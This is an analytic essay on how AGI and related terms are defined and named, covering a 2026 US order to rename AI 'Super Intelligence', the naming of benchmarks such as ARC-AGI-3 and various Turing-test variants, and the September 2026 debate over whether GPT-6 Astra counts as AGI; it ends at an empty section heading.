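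Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School coined "jagged AGI" in *On Jagged AGI* (2025) for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often takes an expert to know where to trust them. In one example, he changed an old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because the boy is her son. In his version the surgeon is willing to operate, but OpenAI's model o3 still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother. The term describes how uneven a system's abilities are, but Mollick doesn't specify how many superhuman areas a system needs to qualify.

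The newest of these terms is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues propose in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue, as Majumdar does, that people are not truly general, so a machine that matches them would not be either. Their term means an intelligence that can learn to exceed people at any important task people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no skill. It describes what a system can learn rather than what it can already do. This is close to Shanahan's definition of AGI, but the system must eventually reach a higher level of skill. The definition sets no time limit for the learning, and someone has to decide which tasks are important.

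In the table, AGI means a system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Most of these terms could apply to a system that isn't AGI, or fail to apply to one that is.

| Term | AGI that would not qualify | System that might qualify without being AGI |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | One that costs more to run than the workers it could replace | None, because it must do every task |
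| Transformative AI | One that the law keeps out of most workplaces | A collection of narrow systems that together run farms and factories |
| Powerful AI | One that works at the standard of an ordinary adult | A brilliant scientist and programmer that misreads people |
| Artificial capable intelligence | One that needs approval at every step | A very good online trader |
| Jagged AGI | One with even abilities | One far above people at some tasks and below them at most |
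| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | One whose skills are all built in | A fast learner that has not yet learnt much |

None of the six terms therefore replaces "AGI", though each can be better for a particular purpose. For example, a company deciding whether to replace its staff needs to know about cost, and a finance ministry needs to know about growth.

### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the problem is organising a field around one contested idea, whatever its name. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people seem to share an aim because they use the same word. Joscha Bach's compact learner and the OpenAI charter's economic machine, for example, would require quite different research. Another is "generality debt", which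 builds up when researchers use a flexible term to put off deciding what they are making and for whom. A small example is DeepMind leaving "most" undecided.

The other four concern how a field chooses and pursues its aims. Vague concepts encourage bad science, because a claim about AGI is hard to refute when nobody has specified what would count against it. Funding and luck, instead of merit, may determine which goal prevails. Researchers may treat the choice of goal as purely technical, though a definition based on economically valuable work, for instance, leaves out unpaid care for children and old people. People outside the field have little say in the choice. The paper recommends pursuing several goals at once, making them more specific, and having a wider group of people choose them.

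Precise definitions answer part of this criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery specifies ten domains and a pass mark, so readers can see what they mean by AGI and disagree with it. But a precise goal may still be a poor one, so the battery doesn't address the problems of luck or exclusion. A better defence of AGI as a goal is that generality has practical value. General language models now translate, summarise and write programs, tasks that used to need separate systems, and researchers who pursued only specific goals might have developed such models later or not at all. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept that and still want fewer people to pursue generality. Their proposal is about what researchers should aim for, so a forecaster could agree with all of it and still need a name for the ability whose arrival they are forecasting.

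In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no clear moment separates AI systems that are AGI from those that are not. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose test left no doubt that it worked and whose consequences were immediate. The economic effects of AI come from businesses adopting it. They have to redesign products and retrain people, which usually takes years or decades after the invention. If a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses would therefore still not know how to plan, and governments would still not know which safety measures to take.

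One reply is that AI could have some effects before it is widely adopted. A single criminal with a capable enough system could do great harm while most firms were still running trials. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that one should then measure the dangerous skill, since a system could have it without being AGI, and they seem to be right. AI that does AI research is a harder case for them. A laboratory that automated its own work could make rapid progress before anyone outside had adopted the technology, and breadth of ability might matter here because research draws on many skills. In a joint article later in 2025 with the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, they accepted that "strong AGI", if somebody built and deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology. They therefore accept that some level of ability would matter enormously, but deny that the word "AGI" alone identifies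 it.

### A loose name for an era

"AGI" could become the name of a period with no exact starting date, like "the Bronze Age", and some of OpenAI's language already suggests this use. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called AGI "a weakly defined term" in his blog post *Three Observations* (2025). In an interview that December, he suggested accepting a fuzzy period in which some people think AGI exists and others do not, and moving on to defining superintelligence. By September 2026, according to Live Science, OpenAI was claiming that the "AGI era" had begun.

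A loose word is good enough for a conversation about what children should study, and nobody can stop people from using one. But "AGI" is also used for a threshold, which money can depend on, so a claim that AGI has arrived sounds like the report of a test result even when the speaker means an era like the Bronze Age. A speaker who means the era can avoid the confusion by naming the years, as in "the AI of the late 2020s". Altman's suggestion also makes the term for the next level more important, and within a year that term had acquired a second meaning too.

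### The American order on "Super Intelligence"

Researchers already use "superintelligence" for the top level of DeepMind's scale. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. A week later, Trump signed an executive order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

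Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text of the order. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Existing regulations, contracts and grants can stay as they are. The order defines the new term by referring to the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments.

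A supermarket's program for predicting tomorrow's bread sales fits that description, so it now counts as Super Intelligence in a federal report. The order's justification for the new name is that the abilities of "today's frontier systems" far exceed what the founders of the field imagined. That may be a reason to give the most advanced systems their own name, but the order gives the same name to everything that was previously called AI. The DeepMind renaming kept a demanding rule for what qualifies, while the order's rule lets very simple programs qualify as Super Intelligence.

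The overlap with the research term immediately causes confusion. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) objects that scientists use the word for AI that is better than people at every conceivable task, and that current models are nowhere near it. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, meaning one type of AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The White House was soon using the term to describe America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services. A law can define its own terms, so the order would not make the proposed ban cover America.gov, but a voter who heard both announcements could understandably think it would.

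California's governor responded with an order on 30 September. Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged* quotes the order, which tells state agencies to keep using "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government", unless the law requires otherwise. Its preamble says that a new name cannot distract people from a failure to deal with the risks. A company that sells the same chatbot to federal and Californian agencies may now have to describe it in two ways. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals to federal agencies, but consider keeping the old terms when they cite existing laws and contracts. It also notes that the order places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties.

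The federal order did begin a search for a new definition, giving the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legal wording that reflects the abilities described in the order's opening section. These include amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. Neither ability has a scale to measure it, and ordinary tools such as microscopes also amplify ingenuity. The adviser also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the old one. No proposal seems to have become public by the start of December, and Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not specify whether it will. Only Congress can change the statute, and the president's party will not control the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses in the November elections.

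On the day of the deadline, Trump complained in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial". He wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably require a formal process that weighs costs against benefits, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. Even a successful rule would only spread the term further, without making it clearer which systems it should describe.

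### What a new name has to do

Radio engineers call the frequencies from 30 to 300 megahertz "very high". When they began to use higher ones, they added "ultra high", "super high" and "extremely high". These names are nearly useless as descriptions, and few people could put them in order. But each name refers to a band with fixed limits, so "very high frequency" still means what it meant before anyone used the higher bands.

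A name for a level of AI can stay useful after systems pass that level if it comes with an entry rule that does not change when better systems appear. "Powerful AI" will sound dated once there is something more powerful, but this would not matter if Amodei's description included a test for being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. "Super Intelligence" in the order's sense has a rule, but it marks the same boundary as "artificial intelligence". If it caught on, researchers would also need another word for machines that outperform everyone. "Transformative AI", defined by Cotra's growth rate, does better because it marks a threshold that no level of AGI marks, and researchers can check it against economic statistics, though only after the growth has happened.

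DeepMind's names come close to meeting these conditions, but the rule behind them doesn't specify what share of tasks is required or which tools the skilled adults may use. An evaluator could specify both by writing "Competent AGI, on 80% of task families, against skilled adults without AI in 2026". This is too clumsy for a headline, but a reader in 2036 would still know which systems it referred to.

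## What does the name of a test claim?

The name of a test can mislead people more than the name of a level, because most people who hear a result never see the questions. Someone who reads that a system has beaten a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 could reasonably conclude that it has AGI, though the designers say that even a perfect score would not prove this. Two recent tests are named after Turing but involve no imitation. Plainer names would prevent some of these mistakes, but people also exaggerate results on tests with modest names.

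### McDermott's warning

Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, himself most of all. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding. Renaming the loop doesn't change how the program runs, so if the program then seems less intelligent, part of the earlier impression came from the name.

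He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction in AI, extended the warning to benchmarks in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it tests, and journalists then report a good score as if the machine had that skill. One headline read "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", when machines had only beaten people on one benchmark.

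### Can any benchmark be general?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book. Grover, a Sesame Street puppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He finds a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and finally a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark can't represent general ability either, because every dataset is finite and reflects when, where and why somebody made it.

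"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" examines claims about vision and language rather than AGI. One of the creators of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States and only 1% from China. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) covers only English, and its tasks consist of classifying single sentences or pairs of them. Its designers collected 30 suggestions from colleagues and chose among them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and file formats. Nevertheless, when a Microsoft model scored higher than people on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

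A finite test can be representative. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions if the pollsters choose them at random from a list of all voters. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that require language, so nobody can sample them at random. Raji and colleagues therefore don't think adding more tasks to a benchmark would help. They would reserve benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or trying to make it fail.

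They also complain that designers choose tasks for convenience instead of using a theory of the abilities being tested. This complaint applies less to the batteries of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Burnell and colleagues, which both start from research on human abilities. Those batteries can still omit something important, but a critic can find what is missing by comparing them with the theory.

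### How often do designers define what they measure?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked the construct validity of benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, a language model and finally 29 experts narrowed these to 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. An expert then answered questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's conclusions.

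Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but the experts considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, because the term had many possible meanings or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is an example. The share of all 445 benchmarks with a widely accepted definition was therefore only

$$0.782 \times 0.522 \approx 41\%.$$

About half the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

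These percentages are approximate, since experts can disagree about whether a definition is contested. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

People can read too much into a score even when the test has a modest name. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, whose name stands for "grade school math" and the roughly 8,000 problems it contains. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics. Its creators also offered it as a way to study reasoning, but a good score is much weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general.

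*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a way to check whether benchmarks should share a name. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The scores should also agree less closely with scores on benchmarks of other abilities. The second condition matters because, as Krakauer found, models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most others, so two benchmarks can agree without measuring the same ability. Nobody can yet run this check on ARC-AGI-3 and Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, because only two models have a published AGI score.

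### Tests that borrow Turing's name

Mustafa Suleyman rejects the original Turing test because, as Fortune (2023) quotes him, "It doesn’t tell us anything about what the system can do or understand". He still calls his own proposal the "Modern Turing Test". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, a machine should turn $100,000 into $1 million through online trade. No judge has to mistake the machine for a person, and suppliers and customers could know they were dealing with an AI. Like Turing's test, it replaces an argument about the nature of intelligence with something one can observe, but the two tests share nothing else.

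A pass would show that a machine had made a lot of money once, and it might have done so by luck. If it could stake everything on a fair gamble that paid ten times the stake, it would pass one time in ten. If ten companies each let a machine try this, the chance that at least one would pass is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

Restricting the machine to trade makes such a gamble harder to arrange, but requiring it to succeed several times would be a better safeguard. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reports that Suleyman regards a pass as a milestone on the way to AGI, which is a weaker claim than the test's name might suggest.

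In *Turing Test 2.0*, Mappouras (2025) claims much more. He distinguishes information that a system can use to do something from information that it has but cannot use, and defines general intelligence as the ability to make the unusable information usable without help. His example is Turing's work on the German Enigma code. The intercepted messages had always contained repeated phrases, such as weather reports, but these became useful only when Turing noticed that he could search for them. To pass a test of this kind, a system must work out how to do something it could not do before, with no feedback except whether it has passed or failed, and then do it consistently. The test does not involve imitation or comparison with people.

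Mappouras asked four chatbots for a picture of a clock showing half past six. All four could explain where the hands should go, but most of the pictures showed them near the 10 and the 2, as most online photographs of clocks do. ChatGPT sometimes produced a roughly correct picture after hints and corrections, and the other three never did. The results were similar when he asked for a hexagonal stop sign.

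Mappouras holds that a system that passes *any* test of this kind has general intelligence, while failing one proves little. A chatbot that worked out how to draw hexagonal stop signs reliably would qualify, even if it never learnt anything else. This is a very low standard for "general" intelligence. It is also hard to confirm that the chatbot worked out the answer for itself, since developers rarely publish their training data. He acknowledges that developers could add the missing pictures to that data, and proposes further tests that don't depend on guessing what is in it.

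By contrast, *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) proposes an enhanced test that keeps both the name and the imitation, so the name is accurate. But the paper also calls the Turing test a potential "ultimate evaluation of general intelligence". The main problem with that claim is that a machine still only has to do as well as the human witness.

### Tests named after the goal

Chollet's puzzles were originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, 2024) explains that the name became ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with other things called ARC. Any addition would have done this, but "AGI" also made a claim about what the puzzles measured. In September 2024, ARC Prize's home page called them "the only formal benchmark of AGI". The puzzles had not changed. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* describes them more modestly as a set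 of analogy puzzles.

ARC Prize now claims less for ARC-AGI-3 than the name suggests. At launch, it warned that reaching the maximum score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score. A pass shows that a system can learn small games with fixed rules about as efficiently as people do. Under McDermott's remedy, the benchmark would have a neutral name such as G0035. Astra's result would still be impressive, because it learnt dozens of unfamiliar games without instructions. If Turing Test 2.0 were renamed in the same way, a pass might mean only that a system had produced a correct picture of a stop sign.

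"AGI score" is a more accurate name, since Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%. But other people define AGI differently. A system that scored 100% might not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about work. "Ten-domain cognitive score" would be duller, but it wouldn't imply that the test measures AGI under every definition.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is meant to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Closed-ended questions have a definite answer that a marker can check. The name leaves out both "closed-ended" and "academic", so it could suggest that once machines pass, people will have nothing left to test them on. A pass would show that a system can answer very difficult academic questions, but not that it can choose a research question, run a project for a month or work with other people. Even the narrower claim to be the final benchmark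 of its kind is a prediction, since somebody could still write a harder exam.

### Are ambitious names worth the confusion?

An ambitious name can attract people to a difficult problem. According to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, Chollet wanted the competition to steer research back towards AGI. He reports that 1,430 teams entered in 2024 and that start-ups changed their priorities to work on the puzzles. Including the aim in the name also invites useful criticism, because people can ask whether grid puzzles are a good test of AGI.

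But the prize money may explain much of this interest. Raji and colleagues describe earlier competitions that offered money and a useful problem without suggesting that the winner would be close to general intelligence. These include a face recognition challenge on which the US government spent more than $6.5 million and Netflix's prize for better film recommendations.

Once people accept a benchmark as a measure of general progress, they may also neglect whatever it leaves out. Raji and colleagues recount that in the 1960s chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching through sequences of moves and neglect other problems and methods. But they also credit ImageNet with making the rise of deep learning possible, so concentrating on one benchmark can be very productive. ImageNet's influence did not depend on a grand name, so designers could keep most of the benefits by giving a test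 a plain name and explaining their larger aim in the paper.

### Renaming a result

Jones and Bergen's result for GPT-4.5 dates from March 2025, according to Erika Johnson, who writes for the University of California. People often shorten it to "GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test", but a fuller description would include five things:

| Part | GPT-4.5's result |
|---|---|
| Ability | Seeming human in casual written conversation |
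| Human baseline | The students and paid online workers who competed against it, whom judges chose in 27% of games |
| Conditions | Untrained judges, who questioned both parties for up to five minutes |
| Version | GPT-4.5, with a prompt to play an introverted young person who uses slang |
| Date | March 2025 |

One could then write: "In results reported in March 2025, untrained judges picked GPT-4.5, playing an introverted young person, as the human over a real person in 73% of 254 text conversations of up to five minutes." A headline could be "GPT-4.5 passes for human in five-minute chats". Neither would lead a reader to think the model had shown general intelligence. From the longer one, readers can also easily see what to ask next, such as how the model did without the persona.

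The judges belong in the description because a machine could pass with one judge and fail with another on the same replies. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) points out that a machine's replies may contain evidence of their origin that the judge fails to use. The paper reports that people found GPT-5's replies harder to identify than GPT-4's, and that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at identifying replies when it acted as the judge.

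## Has general intelligence been reached, and by whose definition?

Machines already have general intelligence by the definition that four professors defended in *Nature* in February 2026, which requires a language model to be about as broadly able as an individual person. Nobody knows whether machines meet most stricter definitions, because nobody has given the relevant tests to a current system. Two technology executives announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, citing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, but they did not name a pass mark that it had reached.

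### The case for yes

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 argument, made an early case that general intelligence had been reached. As Krakauer recounts, the paper pointed to GPT-4's ability to solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. The best-known recent version of the argument is the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, and his three colleagues work in machine learning, linguistics and data science.

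They start from a common definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). In a passage quoted in Feser's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), they explain that such a system needs enough breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance within each field). They use clear cases to judge how much is enough: a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. They think any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary.

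Chen and colleagues say a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass people, according to Johnson's article for the University of California. A surgeon who can't follow a proof in number theory still has general intelligence, so the same gap should not disqualify a machine.

They sort evidence of general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, and they count GPT-4.5's passing of the imitation test as evidence of it. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third should not be required because few people reach it.

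Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026) counts ten objections that the commentary addresses. These are six of them:

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Models only recombine their training text | They can solve new, unpublished mathematics problems |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances were different |
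| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as always accurate, would be intelligent though it only answers questions |
| They state falsehoods confidently | People have false memories and biases too |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year |

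Chen and colleagues are right that critics often ask more of machines than of people. But there is good reason to want more evidence about a machine, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also learn a card game and remember yesterday's lunch. The same medal is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities. GPT-5, for example, received full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery and none for long-term memory storage.

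### The replies

Two of the replies appeared in *Nature*. In one, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as black boxes that we can judge only by their behaviour. He argues that we cannot explain human behaviour without appealing to intelligence, because nobody fully understands how the human mind works. But he says we do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next token, and that this is enough to explain what they do. To establish AGI, one would need to find behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

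No machine could meet this condition, since everything a machine does results from its mechanism. Knowing that a model learnt to predict text also explains very little about how it solves a particular problem. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, but this doesn't explain how anybody does algebra.

In the other reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version of this argument. They say that good behaviour on a test can come from a process that will fail elsewhere. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason about people. In research that the three cite, language models often agreed with human evaluators about how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or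 contradictory, the people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

This is a better objection than Vannacci's, because it predicts mistakes to look for in newer models. Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but such figures depend on how quickly firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do.

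The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, compares judging a machine by its answers to judging fruit by its appearance. A quick look in a grocery shop is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if we knew that many people were making convincing imitations. He thinks we should likewise take into account how a machine came to produce its answers. This supports asking for more varied tests. Maudlin goes further and holds that no output could ever be enough, because a huge lookup table could produce it. Like Block's argument, this objection does not apply to a definition based on what a system can do.

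Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with people, yet accuse those who require a body of bias towards the human case. An alien that communicated only by radio might be intelligent, but it would not meet their definition if controlling a body counts as a cognitive task. Chen and colleagues could avoid this problem by excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. Elisa Freschi objects to the chess example because a small child learns language from far less material than a model needs. This is a difference in intelligence under Chollet's definition, but under a definition based on skill it is only a difference in how the skill was learned.

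A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks that models should have to outperform individual people, because they have far more data, memory and energy. Another reader asks which thing is supposed to be intelligent, since the line between one model and the next depends largely on how companies package them. This matters because GPT-4.5 passed the imitation test but later models won the olympiad medals, so one would need to check that a single system reaches both tiers.

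Feser rejects the whole approach. He objects that the definition may be circular, since "cognitive" may just mean "requiring intelligence", and that it cannot distinguish intelligence from imitation. A list of tasks solves the first problem but not the second, because for Feser intelligence means forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and he holds that computers can only simulate this. No test score could change his mind, so his disagreement with Chen is not about how good the models are.

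### September 2026

In March 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already declared on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had been achieved (Kahn 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). According to R&D World, he defined AGI at that time as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

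OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, published by Axios, reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI.

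Brockman had boasted about Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation called the result meaningful progress but added, in a statement quoted by Information Age, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence for that claim.

Three days later Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

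Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang did have one, which is a reason to check his claim but not evidence against it.

The lack of a clear definition is the more serious problem. The AGI Society found no definition in Brockman's statement, while The Next Web reports that he used OpenAI's phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase sets no threshold for when a system qualifies. In comments to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the systems are being compared with and what they are smarter at. Sam Altman, Brockman's colleague,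 had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, though he also suggested that it was "sort of" here.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In his answer, Marcus referred to ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they made a bet on these tasks in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They agree that doing eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

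| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols that software can check |

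Marcus and Brundage's list keeps four of the five tasks in Marcus's older test of AGI and drops cooking, because they excluded robotics. Developers may not use ten completely separate systems, but they may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two from the last row. Hardly anyone can write a prize-worthy book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, let alone do two of the row's four tasks, so nearly every generally intelligent person would fail. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, though passing would be strong evidence that it has it. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, but the list predates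 that definition by ten months and is much harder in places.

### Which tests has Astra taken?

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed since 1950. Astra also has results on ARC-AGI-3 and many benchmarks of particular skills. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of business tasks that involve several steps and applications.

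For two of the older tests, the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the Society had to rely on earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it creates something that its designers cannot explain from how they designed the machine. Researchers have also proposed measures of general intelligence that nobody has applied directly to Astra. Some historical tests require a body. In Steve Wozniak's, for example, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

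The Society also warns against crediting one model with another's achievements. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra only converted it into a form that software could check. The conversion is some evidence of success at the last of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, though the bet's suggested standard is success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

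The table compares this evidence with the main definitions and tests. Its last column shows whether people disagree mostly about what Astra can do (facts) or about what should count as AGI (threshold).

| Definition or test | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra | Verdict | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth comparable to a person's | Strong results in mathematics, computer use and learning games | Met, if earlier models met it | Threshold |
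| Forrester: the first of four stages of AGI | Wrote its own tools and learnt within a session | Met, according to Forrester | Threshold |
| Imitation test | Results from other models only | Untested | Threshold |
| Competent AGI: the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Separate benchmarks, but no broad comparison with skilled adults | Untested | Both |
| Legg's minimal AGI: no failure at anything people typically can do | Learning apparently ends with the session | Not met, if that counts as a failure | Facts |
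| AGI score of 100% | No published score; the same memory problem | Not met, if the battery confirms the problem | Facts |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on business tasks; no body | Not met if physical work counts; otherwise untested | Both |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learnt as efficiently | Near-perfect results on small games | Untested outside such games | Facts |
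| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Partial evidence on games and proofs; no ruling | Untested | Threshold |
| Huang in March: creating a billion-dollar company | No known example | Untested | Facts |

If a definition of general intelligence requires every ability, one confirmed failure is enough to show that a system does not meet it. Competent AGI requires only most abilities, so evaluators would need results on a wide range of tasks to decide either way.

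Forrester's verdict depends on a low threshold. The consultancy defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning, collaborating and building tools, but at the first stage a system need only act effectively within one domain, under close supervision. Forrester describes Astra as just over the threshold for two of the three abilities, and calls collaboration the weak one. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria 13 months earlier, but a system that works in one domain under supervision is not what most people mean by general intelligence.

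### Facts and thresholds

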